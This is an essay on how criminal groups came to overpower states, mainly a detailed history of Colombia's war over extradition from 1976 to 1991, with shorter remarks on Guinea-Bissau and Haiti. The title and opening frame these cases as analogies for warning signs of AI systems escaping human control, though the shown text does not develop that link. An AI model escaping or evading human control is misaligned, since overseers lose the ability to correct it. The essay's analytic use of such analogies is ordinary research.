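# When criminal power exceeds the state: Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti, and what they suggest about warning signs for rogue AI

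## What it means to contain organized crime, and three ways containment fails

Organized crime is lawbreaking by groups that work together for profit over years. They traffic drugs, smuggle people and goods, extort money from businesses, and use bribes or violence to keep the police from interfering. Nearly every country has some organized crime, but most contain it, meaning that the groups stay too weak to choose the laws, command the army or shut the police out of a city. Containment failed in Colombia in the 1980s, when Pablo Escobar and other cocaine traffickers went to war with the government over a single policy. It also failed in Guinea-Bissau, a small West African country where army officers and politicians took over the protection of cocaine shipments, and in Haiti, where a coalition of gangs overran much of the capital, Port-au-Prince, in 2024.

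Some researchers who work on the risk of AI systems escaping human control study cases like these because criminal organizations have long pursued their own aims outside the law, and no government has eliminated them. The researchers want to know what usually keeps such capable agents contained, and whether anyone could have predicted the cases where containment failed.

### Force, capacity and containment

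Most writers on crime and politics start from the definition of the state in Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defines the state by its characteristic means, physical force, rather than by any goal. A state is the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others, such as security guards, may use force only as far as the state permits. The word "successfully" makes statehood partly a question of fact. A government can have ministries and a seat at the United Nations and still fail Weber's test in the districts where gunmen decide who may pass through.

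In a less famous passage of the same lecture, Weber says that rulers need material means, such as weapons and money, and a staff that obeys in order to keep ruling. He thought the staff obeys partly because it believes the ruler is legitimate, but also because of pay, social honor and the fear of losing both. A trafficker who offers an army officer several times his salary is competing with the state for that officer's obedience.

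State capacity is a government's practical ability to police, judge, tax and administer its territory. It varies within a state as well as between states. Colombia in the 1980s held elections, collected taxes and kept a large army, but it could not protect its judges from assassination.

No government has a complete monopoly on force or unlimited capacity, so it is more useful to ask what criminal groups can do where the state falls short. Containment is a lasting condition in which organized crime persists but criminal groups cannot dictate policy, control institutions or keep the state out of territory. Breakdown occurs when they can do any of these.

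### Why governments settle for containment

Almost every government prohibits the cocaine and heroin trades outright, but officials tend to judge themselves by whether the trades are growing. Antonio Maria Costa, then head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), said in remarks broadcast on Drug Truth Network's *Cultural Baggage* (2007) that world drug cultivation, production and consumption had lost the upward momentum of earlier decades, and that this was what he meant by containment. Three months later he put numbers on the problem in the UN's *UNODC Says World Drug Problem Contained, But Not Solved* (2008): fewer than 5 percent of adults used illicit drugs, no more than 25 million people were problem users, and drugs killed perhaps 200,000 people a year, a tenth as many as alcohol.

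Costa was measuring the size of a market, not the political condition defined above, and he conceded that stable world totals hid deterioration in some countries. The *Global Organized Crime Index 2025* (2025), a set of country scores from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organization in Geneva, cites a UN estimate that about 316 million people used drugs in 2023, 28 percent more than a decade earlier. Drug use has grown well past the level that Costa called contained, yet most governments still write their own laws and police their own capitals. The market can therefore grow a great deal without causing political breakdown, though it can also cause a breakdown in a small country while world totals hardly change.

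Attempts to abolish organized crime fail partly because, as long as buyers pay, somebody else can profit from filling the gap left by a seizure or an arrest. Synthetic drugs, unlike cocaine, don't depend on a crop that needs particular land and climate. GI-TOC points out that their producers can set up a laboratory close to their customers and buy many of the ingredients legally. In LASA Forum's *Violent Pluralism and Crime in Latin America*, the political scientist Enrique Desmond Arias argues that where illicit economies are large and powerful guns are easy to get, many states will find it more effective, and even cheaper, to manage violent groups than to try to assert control over them.

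Not everyone accepts an aim as modest as containment. GI-TOC's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes one camp that wants international cooperation and harm reduction, and another, which has gained ground in recent years, that favors military force and hard-line prohibition. It also credits some tough laws with real effects, including the US RICO Act, which lets prosecutors charge a criminal enterprise as a whole, and Italy's article 416-bis, which makes belonging to a mafia a crime. These laws seriously damaged particular organizations, but the illegal trades continued, which is roughly the result to expect from successful containment.

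### Policy, institutions and territory

In Colombia, containment failed when traffickers coerced the state into changing its policy on extradition, the handing over of suspects to another country for trial. They feared extradition because American courts and prisons were much harder to bribe or frighten than Colombian ones. To stop it, they killed judges, politicians and journalists and bombed cities. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing calls violence meant to change policy "violent lobbying". In 1991 a new constitution banned the extradition of native-born Colombians. Escobar had no need to replace the state if he could change the one rule that threatened him, and the ministries, courts and army all survived.

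In Guinea-Bissau, containment failed because state institutions were captured. *State capture* (2025), by the intergovernmental democracy organization International IDEA, defines capture as influence over state institutions so strong that they use public power for the captors' private benefit, at the public's expense. Earlier definitions assumed that the captors were private businessmen or groups outside government, but the report notes that researchers now recognize captors inside the state too. This broader definition fits Guinea-Bissau. GI-TOC's *Cocaine politics in West Africa* (2022) found that cocaine profits had paid for a durable "protection network" within the state, made up of officials who sell traffickers safe passage and freedom from arrest. The country has almost no mafia-style groups. ENACT's *Guinea-Bissau* profile, part of an African crime index that scores countries from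 1 to 10, gives such groups a 1.0 and criminals embedded in the state an 8.5.

In Haiti the state lost territory, which is the plainest failure of Weber's test. From February 2024 gangs attacked prisons and dozens of official buildings, according to BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026), from a German-run index of political and economic change. The police could enter much of the capital only by fighting their way in. As the state lost its monopoly of force, self-defense groups also took up arms. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) cites a UN count of 572 suspected gang associates killed by these groups in 2025 by September, many with no verified link to a gang. It adds that some of the groups reportedly operated alongside police units.

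Gang rule over a neighborhood is not by itself a breakdown. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues observe in *Gang rule* that criminal groups govern millions of people, settling disputes and providing security, even in strong states. Residents there often vote, pay taxes and call the police about matters the gang leaves alone. Port-au-Prince is different because the state could not return to large areas of the city when it chose to.

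These forms of failure overlap, and each country's label marks only the most prominent one. The Haitian gangs that seized territory also coerced the government, as criminal groups had in Colombia, by demanding that the acting prime minister, Ariel Henry, resign. Their coalition, Viv Ansanm, later demanded political recognition, which GI-TOC's *Risk Bulletin* described as a challenge to the country's political order. In Colombia, insurgents and criminal groups governed parts of the countryside, and Arias recounts that armed groups played a growing part in supporting electoral campaigns.

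### Why "exceeds the state" is a relative claim

Criminal groups can become more powerful than the state in three ways. Traffickers may grow rich and well armed while the government stays as strong as it was. The government may lose its police, revenue or legitimacy while the gangs hardly change. Often both happen together, and each makes the other worse.

GI-TOC's index scores every country separately on criminality and on resilience to it, using twelve resilience indicators such as courts, law enforcement and territorial integrity. Guinea-Bissau's cocaine trade scores 8.5, about the same as the South American average of 8.42. These cocaine scores are expert judgments of how heavily the trade weighs on a country, not measurements of tonnage. Guinea-Bissau's resilience score is only 2.67, against a world average of 4.78. A cocaine flow that police could handle in Spain can overwhelm most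 of the Guinea-Bissau government's capacity to respond.

The same reasoning explains how Haiti's gangs could do something Escobar never did, even though they had nothing like his fortune. They faced a far weaker police force than Colombia's, and the Kenyan-led mission that arrived to help it had fewer than 1,000 personnel and, as Human Rights Watch reports, too little money. Whether a gang can defeat the police depends on their relative strength, so no particular number of gunmen or dollars marks the point at which a state is in danger.

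A government can also be far stronger than a criminal group overall but weaker at the point the group attacks. Escobar's men could never have beaten the Colombian army in battle, but they only needed to be better at reaching a judge than the state was at guarding him.

Adding police does not always weaken gangs. Blattman and colleagues show that state and gang rule are sometimes complements. A gang may keep its streets orderly and its residents loyal to avoid raids and arrests, so a greater police presence can give it more reason to govern. Their evidence comes from Medellín, Escobar's own city, long after his death. It concerns everyday rule over neighborhoods, so we can infer little from it about a state fighting for its capital.

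### Rivals or partners

All of these terms, including "exceeds," imply that criminals and the state are separate parties with opposed interests. Scholars disagree about how true this is.

The case for treating the state and organized crime as rivals is that they cannot both decide who uses force in the same street, and that they fight each other. Traffickers bomb governments that oppose them, and in 1992 the Sicilian mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, prosecutors who had worked against it. This view is also useful in practice because it assumes that the state has a public purpose, which a policeman betrays when he sells protection to a smuggler, and which laws and courts can be built to defend. The governments that prepared the UN convention against organized crime in the 1990s took a similar view. GI-TOC recalls that they had in mind mafia-style groups that defied the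 state and stood largely outside it.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) asked how states arose. He began with the word "protection", which can mean shelter from a danger or the payment a gangster demands for not causing one. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. Governments have often done the same, by provoking wars and then taxing their subjects for defense.

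Tilly borrowed the arithmetic from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince needs 50 million pounds to hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line, but collects 75 million in taxes for this protection. He keeps the surplus of 25 million as tribute. If one of his merchants pays 10 pounds of that tax for safe access to markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, the merchant is 5 pounds better off than they are and has a reason to support the prince. A shipowner who pays a corrupt union boss to prevent strikes is in the same position if his competitors still face strikes.

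On this account, kings, lords, tax collectors, pirates and bandits in early modern Europe stood on one continuum. Kings commissioned pirates in wartime and hired bandits to raid their enemies. The line between legitimate and illegitimate force became firm only as one party disarmed the rest. The Tudors did this to the great lords of England, and Louis XIII began to do it in France in the 1620s by razing the castles of rebel nobles. The winners became more than successful racketeers because their wars were expensive. They needed taxes, their subjects resisted, and rulers offered guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal in return for compliance.

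Tilly ended with states that had skipped this bargaining. Countries created by decolonization, or by the decisions of stronger powers, had received more of their military organization from abroad, so no domestic bargain restrained their armies. Such an army overshadows every other institution and has a strong incentive to seize the state. The description suits Guinea-Bissau, where a successful coup could bring in fees from traffickers, although Tilly was writing about client states in general, two decades before cocaine made the country notorious.

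Tilly offered the argument as an analogy and admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". The argument is also about how states began. A monarchy's origins as a racket do not make a present-day government with working courts a racket, since by Tilly's own reasoning the courts distinguish the two.

The better evidence for entanglement is recent. Arias argues that armed groups have been a regular part of how Latin American democracies work, with politicians using them to win votes and intimidate opponents. Across the 193 countries in its index, GI-TOC finds that officials and others embedded in the state are the most influential type of criminal actor, averaging 6.04, and mafia-style groups the least, at 3.95. But GI-TOC attributes the low mafia score to how it categorizes criminals, and a world average cannot show how strong a mafia is in the few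 places that have a powerful one. In Haiti, where the gangs look most like an enemy army, GI-TOC (2026) describes them as "neither insurgents nor revolutionaries" and stresses the patronage networks that protect and use them.

Rivalry and partnership are probably best understood as phases of a single relationship. Haitian politicians armed gangs that later turned on the government. Colombian traffickers murdered ministers while they had policemen on the payroll. Guinea-Bissau hardly fits the picture of rivals at all, and it shows why the dispute over rivalry and partnership matters to anyone judging a country's condition from outside. Where criminals and officials are enemies, the murder rate gives some warning. In Bissau, according to GI-TOC's *A murder and a shooting* (2025), traffickers regularly move cocaine by the ton in a market that may be more profitable than ever, yet drug-related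 killings are uncommon. The report finds that the few that occur tend to be political, in coups or assassinations of senior figures.

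## Colombia, 1976 to mid-1989: traffickers turn on the state over extradition

In 1976 agents of the DAS, Colombia's security police, arrested Pablo Escobar, who still carried cocaine himself, in a fairly small bust. *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (Lessing 2012) reports that Escobar bribed and threatened the judges in the case, and had the arresting officers murdered when it looked likely to reach court anyway. Colombians called this method *plata o plomo*, silver or lead. According to *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella 2006), officials working against drugs were often asked that question in their first week on the job.

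*Justice for Justice* (Bonilla Pardo, 1992), an inquiry into attacks on Colombian judges and lawyers, follows one victim of this method. Mariela Espinosa Arango was a municipal judge near Medellín in 1976 when she took on a case involving 39 kilos of cocaine and two arrests. She began to receive threats. In 1977 killers murdered two DAS detectives who had worked on the seizure, and in 1981 they murdered the detectives' former chief. Bonilla Pardo doesn't name the suspects, but the year and the murdered detectives fit Escobar's arrest. The case passed to a judge in the distant city of Pasto, who dropped the charges for good. Espinosa Arango survived two bombings and lost her chambers to a fire in 1982. Assassins killed her in November 1989. Bonilla Pardo thinks the accused wanted revenge and also wanted to erase every trace of their link to the drug trade.

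Few people saw such killings as an attack on the state. Bonilla Pardo counts eleven murders and attempted murders of judges from 1979 to 1982 that clearly arose from their work. They took place in nine departments (provinces), and the culprits varied, including policemen and smugglers. He saw a continuing pattern only in Medellín. The government had meanwhile found ways to bring drug dollars into the economy and left the control of trafficking to judges and the police. He writes that no government considered the trade a serious threat to public order until 1984.

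### An extradition treaty and a private army

Extradition treaties between Colombia and the United States dated back to 1888, but neither country had to surrender its own citizens. The treaty they signed on September 14, 1979 required Colombia to do so, with some exceptions, and covered offenses committed outside US territory. *Extradition and International Cooperation* (Edmonds-Poli and Shirk, 2025) describes a bitter debate in the Colombian Congress, where opponents argued that handing over nationals violated the country's sovereignty or its constitution. Congress approved the treaty in October 1980. President Julio César Turbay was abroad, so one of his ministers, Germán Zea Hernández, signed the approving law on November 3. The treaty took effect in March 1982.

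By then the traffickers had an army, raised to fight guerrillas. M-19, a left-wing guerrilla group, had begun kidnapping traffickers for ransom in the late 1970s. It failed with Carlos Lehder, one of the best-known traffickers, but then seized a relative of Jorge Luis Ochoa, a major trafficker from Medellín and an ally of Escobar. In November 1981 traffickers from across the country, as many as 200 by some accounts, met to agree on a response. Escobar and Lehder argued that only violence would prevent more kidnappings. The others pledged money, men and weapons to a common force, *Muerte a Secuestradores* (Death to Kidnappers), or MAS.

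MAS announced itself by dropping thousands of leaflets over a packed soccer stadium in Cali. Its men then left captured M-19 members bound and gagged outside a Medellín newspaper office. Lessing estimates that MAS captured, tortured and murdered dozens of people, if not hundreds. Army and police units hunting the same guerrillas covertly cooperated with it. Leaders of MAS and M-19 eventually met in Panama, and M-19 freed its hostages and stopped kidnapping traffickers.

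The campaign changed how the traffickers dealt with one another. Until then they had mostly worked separately, and anyone who paid to remove a common danger would also have protected his competitors. Extradition would raise the same problem, because every trafficker would gain if it ended, including those who had contributed nothing. The kidnappings had frightened them into paying together, and MAS left them with a way to pool money and a man to manage the spending. They also divided the US market peacefully for several years.

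Escobar, whose advantage over the others was his skill at violence, collected the contributions and did the fighting. Rubio adds in *Colombia* that Escobar also taxed other traffickers, many of whom paid for fear of reprisal. Having first sold protection from M-19, he was now also selling protection from his own violence, which made him a racketeer in Tilly's sense.

In Lessing's reading, Escobar concluded that if M-19 could stand up to the state, and MAS could stand up to M-19, then MAS could stand up to the state. Other traffickers, including the leaders of the rival Cali cartel, had seen that soldiers and policemen would gladly work with criminals against a shared enemy, so they preferred to make themselves useful to the state and corrupt it from within. Lessing infers both lines of thought largely from what the men did later, but they explain why the two groups of traffickers treated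 the government so differently.

Officers who worked with MAS saw it as help against the guerrillas. It soon moved on to murdering union leaders, teachers, lawyers and journalists, and in February 1983 Attorney General Carlos Jiménez Gómez alleged that military men belonged to it. One of the judges he had assigned to investigate MAS ordered the detention of two retired army sergeants and others in the eastern region of Arauca. The superior court in Villavicencio upheld most of the detentions. In March the judge and two members of that court received death threats, and in May the court's president, Miguel Chávez Rey, was murdered. Bonilla Pardo treats the murder as a consequence of the court's ruling. If he is right, the inquiry into MAS, which traffickers had founded, led to a senior judge's death almost a year before traffickers killed a government minister.

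### Escobar's two years in politics

Escobar also tried to gain influence openly. He paid for soccer fields in the slums of Medellín, organized nearly a hundred neighborhood committees, and built a district for families who had been living on a city dump. He wrote a newspaper column on subjects such as housing, keeping young people off drugs, and revoking the extradition treaty. In 1982 Jairo Ortega, a candidate for Congress, invited Escobar to run as his alternate, which would allow him to sit in Ortega's place. Luis Carlos Galán and Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, the leaders of the anti-corruption movement New Liberalism, rejected the pair at a rally in Medellín. Ortega and Escobar moved to another faction of the Liberal Party and won the seat.

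The political elite had not yet decided what it thought of such men. The news magazine *Semana* profiled Escobar in 1983 as a local Robin Hood, and described with some admiration how his planes and helicopters had made campaigning quick and comfortable. Rubio recounts that the Spanish Socialist Party invited Escobar to Madrid for the inauguration of Felipe González as prime minister. Lessing suggests that Escobar wanted recognition, but also wanted to use his position in Congress to try to make the state tolerate the drug trade by nearly legal means.

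Lara ended this attempt. Belisario Betancur, a Conservative elected president in 1982, made him justice minister, and Lara set out to investigate "hot money", the drug profits that had entered politics and professional soccer. Ortega responded in Congress by presenting a copy of a check from the trafficker Evaristo Porras to New Liberalism and a recording of Porras meeting Lara. Rubio calls this a trap that Escobar had planned in revenge for the rejection in Medellín. Lara then denounced Escobar as a trafficker. *El Espectador*, a national newspaper, reprinted its 1976 report of Escobar's arrest, which disproved his claim that he had no tie to the drug trade. Escobar lost his place in October 1983. Lessing says he was expelled from Congress, while Rubio says his immunity was lifted so that a murder case against him could resume.

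That same month the intelligence services foiled a plot to assassinate Lara and arrested three men. The plot was the most specific warning sign before April 1984 because it identified the victim, but it did not change President Betancur's policy. In November he refused to extradite 23 suspected traffickers to the United States and insisted that Colombian courts try them. His stand against Washington was popular, but its legal grounds were weaker, to judge from the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Extradicion* (1983), a decision its criminal chamber issued three weeks later. The chamber held that the treaty prevailed over domestic rules on where to try a crime, and that if Colombia thought the commitment harmful, its only legal remedy was to withdraw formally from the treaty.

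### The murder of Lara Bonilla

Lara worked closely with US intelligence officers, and in March 1984 Colombian police raided Tranquilandia, a cocaine-processing town that a group of traffickers had built in the Amazon jungle. They seized 14 metric tons of the drug, then the largest haul anywhere. On April 30 two gunmen on a motorcycle shot Lara dead in Bogotá.

Betancur declared a state of emergency. At Lara's funeral he announced that he would extradite traffickers after all, and he soon signed an extradition order for Lehder. Escobar, Lehder and the Ochoas fled to Panama. Betancur had turned down the first US requests, and he changed his mind when the danger at home came to seem worse than the political damage of giving in to Washington. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk emphasize that American pressure had not brought about the change.

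Lessing thinks Escobar killed Lara because Lara enforced the law and would not take a bribe, and his replacement might be easier to bribe. Nobody was being extradited in April 1984, so Escobar had little reason to object to the government's policy. If he did kill Lara to prevent extradition, he made a terrible mistake. In Lessing's view, the murder resembled the 1977 killing of the DAS detectives, but with a much more senior target. Extradition had worried the traffickers for years, but it became the central issue of their war with the state only after the war had started.

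They also wanted to negotiate. They had approached the attorney general in 1983, and in 1984 they met Colombian politicians in Panama and made a formal written proposal. They might have expected an answer because, as the historian Andrés López Restrepo explains in a passage Lessing quotes, Betancur was offering generous peace terms to guerrillas the state had been trying to destroy only a few years before. The traffickers could infer that the government made deals with enemies it failed to defeat. Their offer therefore didn't mean they were ready to stop fighting, because fighting was how a group got the government to negotiate.

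### The Palace of Justice siege

Escobar and other leading traffickers called themselves the Extraditables and fought extradition under the motto "Better a tomb in Colombia than a jail cell in the United States." The Supreme Court was an obvious target because opponents of the extradition treaty had challenged it there several times. *Las responsabilidades del holocausto* (Cardona Alzate, 2022), a study for Colombia's truth commission, calls the court's justices the most threatened officials of the period.

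At about 11:35 on the morning of November 6, 1985, M-19 guerrillas entered through the basement of the Palace of Justice, the Court's seat in Bogotá. The authorities had known for eighteen days of a plan to seize the building, but no soldier was guarding it, and the attackers quickly overcame half a dozen guards and bodyguards. The army counterattacked. Alfonso Reyes Echandía, the president of the Court, begged for a ceasefire, but Betancur never ordered one. After 28 hours, eleven justices and more than twenty other members of the judiciary were dead. Cardona Alzate puts the total death toll at around a hundred and stresses that nobody knows the exact figure; Edmonds-Poli and Shirk give 120.

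The Los Angeles Times' *Murder, Threats, Bribery* (1989) reported that many officials believed the Medellín cartel had financed the attack, but Edmonds-Poli and Shirk find little concrete evidence that M-19 acted for Escobar. The evidence for a link is circumstantial. M-19 opposed extradition on ideological grounds, the siege destroyed files on pending extradition cases, and Lessing notes that Escobar had been on respectful terms with M-19's leaders since the Panama talks. But M-19 also had its own quarrel with Betancur, whom it accused of breaking the 1984 peace agreement, and many former members maintain that they attacked to hold him to account. The fire and the army's assault could have destroyed the files even if the guerrillas had not intended it.

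The official inquiries did not bring agreement. Seven months after the siege, a special tribunal blamed only M-19, not the army or the president. Two decades later, the Supreme Court set up a truth commission of three of its former presidents, who wrote of incomplete truth and a "pact of silence". They open their report, *Informe final de la Comisión de la Verdad* (Gómez Gallego, Herrera Vergara and Pinilla Pinilla, 2010), by conceding that many questions about the basic facts remain.

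In November 1985 politicians argued mainly about the guerrillas, which was reasonable after such a battle. Both houses of Congress condemned M-19 and backed the government, and the Senate praised the army's "heroic" response. Betancur presented the choice as one between democracy and terrorism. César Gaviria, a Liberal congressman and later president, said there should have been a ceasefire and talks, and other critics blamed the peace process. But eleven justices of the country's highest court had just died while the court was considering the extradition treaty, and this mattered a great deal to the traffickers, whether or not they had paid for the attack.

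### How the Court disabled the treaty

The killing continued after the siege. On July 31, 1986, the surviving and newly appointed justices met to mourn another colleague, Hernando Baquero Borda, whom hired gunmen had shot. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Gaceta Judicial* (1986) records his assassination.

On December 12 the Court ruled on a complaint against the 1980 law that had approved the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court of Colombia Halts Extradition of Drug Suspects to U.S* (1986) reported that the Court unanimously found the law unconstitutional because a minister, rather than President Turbay himself, had signed it. To fix this, the new president, Virgilio Barco, signed the text himself two days later, as Law 68 of 1986. Lawyers then disputed whether a later president could sign an old bill or Congress had to pass a new one. On June 25, 1987 the Court struck down Barco's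 version as well. DMS Jurídica (2023) reproduces a later judgment that sets out this sequence. Colombia no longer had a valid law to put the treaty into effect, though the treaty itself had not changed.

The legal scholar Luz Nagle, whom Edmonds-Poli and Shirk cite, believes fear decided the matter. People who publicly supported extradition had been kidnapped or murdered, or had gone abroad. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk think the siege helped move policy toward what the traffickers wanted, because a newly constituted Court made the ruling. But the defect was real and dated from 1980, and opponents had begun to challenge the treaty before the worst of the violence.

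A week after the first decision, Barco issued an emergency decree on drug-trafficking cases, and in March 1987 the Court struck it down because it let military tribunals try civilians. The Corte Suprema de Justicia reasoned in *Es inconstitucional el juzgamiento de civiles por militares* (1987) that the constitution entitles civilians to judges from the judicial branch, and that military courts lie outside it. Justices who cared only about their profession's safety might have been glad to let the army take these cases, but traffickers found civilian judges easier to frighten and had good reason to welcome the ruling. Either legal principle or fear could have led a judge to sign the 1986 and 1987 opinions, so the rulings alone can't show how far intimidation had worked.

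### The toll on judges, journalists and officials

According to Bonilla Pardo, murders and attempted murders of judges and judicial officials that clearly arose from their work increased from an average of 2.75 a year in 1979–1982 to 3.5 in 1983–1984 and 10.5 in 1985–1988, the period that includes the siege. Other counts vary with whom they include. A Colombian news agency counted at least 36 judges killed from the late 1970s to early 1989, excluding the eleven who died in the Palace. *Judges live in fear*, a September 1989 article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gives the judicial association's figure of more than 350 judges and court employees since 1980.

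Many more received threats. Dal Bó and colleagues cite data from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization in Geneva, showing that more than a third of Colombia's judges, 1,600 of 4,500, had received death threats. The national association of judicial employees put the share closer to half. When court staff went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armored cars and metal detectors instead of higher pay. Bribery is harder to measure. In a 1987 survey of 401 judges by a Colombian research institute, 26.7 percent said they had been offered a bribe, but judges who had accepted one had good reason to hide it.

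The threats reached well beyond the courts. In December 1986 assassins killed Guillermo Cano, the editor of *El Espectador*, which had exposed Escobar's arrest record. The judge who charged Escobar with ordering the murder then left the country. Assassins also killed an attorney general, and several justice ministers resigned after they or their families were threatened. Lessing suggests that some of the quiet in the courts during these years may have been a "coerced peace", in which Escobar had little need to kill judges because they were already too frightened to act against him. A fall in murders could therefore have meant that the traffickers were winning.

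Traffickers were responsible for only part of this violence. The International Commission of Jurists' *Law is a dangerous profession in Colombia* (1992) summarizes Bonilla Pardo's findings on 515 attacks and threats against judges and lawyers from 1979 to 1991, including 278 murders. In the 240 cases with a known assailant or motive, he attributed 80 to paramilitary groups, 58 to the drug trade, 48 to state agents and 32 to guerrillas. The judicial association, by contrast, called the killings mostly drug-related. Part of the disagreement arises because the categories overlap, since many paramilitary groups grew out of MAS and some had traffickers as sponsors. In January 1989, near the village of La Rochela, about forty gunmen pretending to be guerrillas murdered two judges and ten other members of a judicial commission that had been investigating killings by death squads. The first reports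 blamed guerrillas, until survivors' testimony pointed to a death squad.

By then traffickers had been free of the treaty for well over a year, and they were still killing people. Rafael Pardo Rueda, a former defense minister, took this as evidence that extradition could not have been the cause of the violence. Lessing answers that Escobar wanted to change the law but was also a fugitive who needed policemen and judges to leave him alone, which no court ruling could give him. His victory over the treaty was also insecure, because in mid-1989 the favorite to win the 1990 presidential election was Luis Carlos Galán, who had thrown Escobar out of New Liberalism and was promising to bring extradition back.

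## Colombia, August 1989 to 1993: the bombing campaign, the ban on extradition and Escobar's defeat

Galán had split the Liberal vote in 1982 by running for president on his own. Lessing explains that Galán rejoined the party in late 1988 on the condition that it choose its next presidential candidate in a primary rather than let party elders decide. On August 18, 1989, gunmen killed him at a campaign rally near Bogotá. That same week, assassins killed an appeals court judge and a police chief.

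President Barco responded within minutes with emergency decrees that allowed the government to extradite drug suspects and confiscate their property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Lords Vow War on Colombia*. Over the next six days, police and soldiers carried out more than 300 raids, detained more than 10,000 people and seized property worth an estimated $200 million. They released most of the detainees without charge. Recovering seized property was harder, because a further decree gave owners ten days to appear in person and prove that they had bought it with legally earned money, which was nearly impossible for fugitives.

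The Supreme Court had struck down the law that put the extradition treaty into effect, so Barco based extradition on emergency powers under a state of siege dating from Lara's murder in 1984, on the penal code, and on reciprocity, the principle that countries honor each other's requests in the expectation of equal treatment. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk note that the Court upheld the practice. President Bush described Barco's measures as reinstating the treaty (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989), but strictly speaking they did not, and extradition now depended on decrees that would lapse if the state of siege ended or the country adopted a new constitution.

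Traffickers murdered Attorney General Carlos Mauro Hoyos in January 1988. When reporters asked Carlos Lemos, the communications minister, why the government had not cracked down after the murder, he said it had believed its existing tools were enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear May Foil Colombia Blitz Despite Gains*.

### "Total and absolute war"

A few days after Galán's death, the Extraditables announced, "Now the fight is with blood," in a communiqué quoted in NZPA-AP's *Drug lords promise to continue killings*. On August 24 they declared "total and absolute war" on the government, "the industrial and political oligarchy", and the journalists and judges who had opposed them, and said they would not spare their enemies' families. Reuters' *Colombia Drug Bosses Declare a 'Total War,' Bomb Parties' Offices* linked the declaration to Washington's request the day before that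 Colombia arrest twelve suspects.

The first attacks came that morning in Medellín. Bombs blew up the offices of the Conservative Party and of a Liberal faction, killing one person, and arsonists burned the country houses of two politicians. Police defused suitcase bombs at two radio networks owned by some of Colombia's richest families. A European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the upper classes were the real target, because they would press Barco to ease off if they were frightened enough.

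Much bigger bombs followed. On September 2 a truck bomb wrecked the Bogotá building of *El Espectador*, whose editor traffickers had murdered in 1986, and injured dozens of people. On November 27 a bomb destroyed Avianca Flight 203 shortly after it left Bogotá for Cali. The usual count is 107 dead on board, while Lessing's total of 110 includes people on the ground. César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as the Liberal candidate, was supposed to be on the plane but didn't take it. On December 6 a bomb outside the headquarters of the DAS in Bogotá killed dozens of people and injured hundreds. The agency's director, Miguel Maza Márquez, survived. He went to prison in 2016 over Galán's murder, after the Supreme Court held that he had weakened Galán's security. Few people doubted that Escobar wanted Galán dead, but the conviction means the killers also had help from inside the state.

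In Medellín, Escobar offered a bounty for each policeman killed, and his gunmen murdered hundreds of ordinary officers there after Barco's crackdown. UCDP's *Medellín Cartel*, an entry in Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, records a threat to kill ten judges for every suspect the government extradited. It classifies the campaign mainly as violence against civilians.

Escobar did not order every political murder of these months. In early 1990 gunmen killed the presidential candidates of two left-wing parties, the Patriotic Union and the recently disarmed M-19. The Colombian authorities wanted Escobar for both murders and for that of a third candidate, but Lessing thinks right-wing paramilitary leaders most likely ordered the killings of the two leftists. Colombians had to make sense of several assassination campaigns at once, and some of the killers had worked for more than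 one sponsor.

The state damaged the cartel in return. Police killed Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, a top cartel leader, in December 1989, and later several of Escobar's other associates. The Los Angeles Times' *Colombia Drug Lord Surrenders* (1991) reports that 49 traffickers were extradited under Barco's decrees. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk cite a figure of only about two dozen Colombian citizens from 1987 to 1991; the higher figure may include foreigners. Barco's crackdown was selective. Human Rights Watch described the drug war of August 1989 as a campaign against the Medellín cartel and complained that it drew attention away from the army's links to paramilitary gangs. The Cali traffickers, who preferred bribery, were under much less pressure and expanded while the Medellín cartel fought the state.

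### Hostages and surrender decrees

In July 1990, shortly before Gaviria became president, the Extraditables declared a truce. Gaviria responded by separating the drug trade from the violence, which Barco had treated as one problem. He argued that the trade was too large to end soon, but that the government could reduce the violence first. He also spoke of alternatives to extradition. His government began to develop a policy of *sometimiento*, or submission to justice, under which traffickers who turned themselves in would receive concessions.

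Within weeks Escobar resumed the war, this time by kidnapping. His men took eleven journalists, including Diana Turbay, whose father had been president when Colombia signed the extradition treaty. Other captives came from the same small circle of Bogotá families, among them an editor of *El Tiempo*, the country's leading newspaper. Two of the journalists died, including Turbay, who was shot in January 1991 during a police raid on the place where she was held.

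Lessing, following Pardo Rueda, thinks the first kidnapping came too early to be a response to the surrender policy. But the hostages soon became very useful to Escobar in shaping that policy. He could hold a hostage for months, threaten her, and release her when he got what he wanted, whereas a bomb frightened the public but left him nothing to trade once it had exploded. The victims' relatives also had access to the president. Some of them formed a group called the Notables, which included two former presidents and carried messages between the two sides. They urged Gaviria to give Escobar the kind of amnesty that Barco had given M-19. The diplomat had predicted something close to this in August 1989, although kidnapping achieved it more effectively than arson had.

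Gaviria refused a political amnesty, but his decrees suggest that his government did negotiate with the traffickers, although it repeatedly said there was nothing to negotiate. The first decree, in September 1990, promised that traffickers who surrendered and confessed would not be extradited, and offered to cut sentences by up to half for those who gave up their profits and informed on associates. Gaviria then added guarantees of human rights and due process. A later decree required traffickers to confess to only one crime instead of all of them. Jorge Luis Ochoa, his two brothers and several others surrendered.

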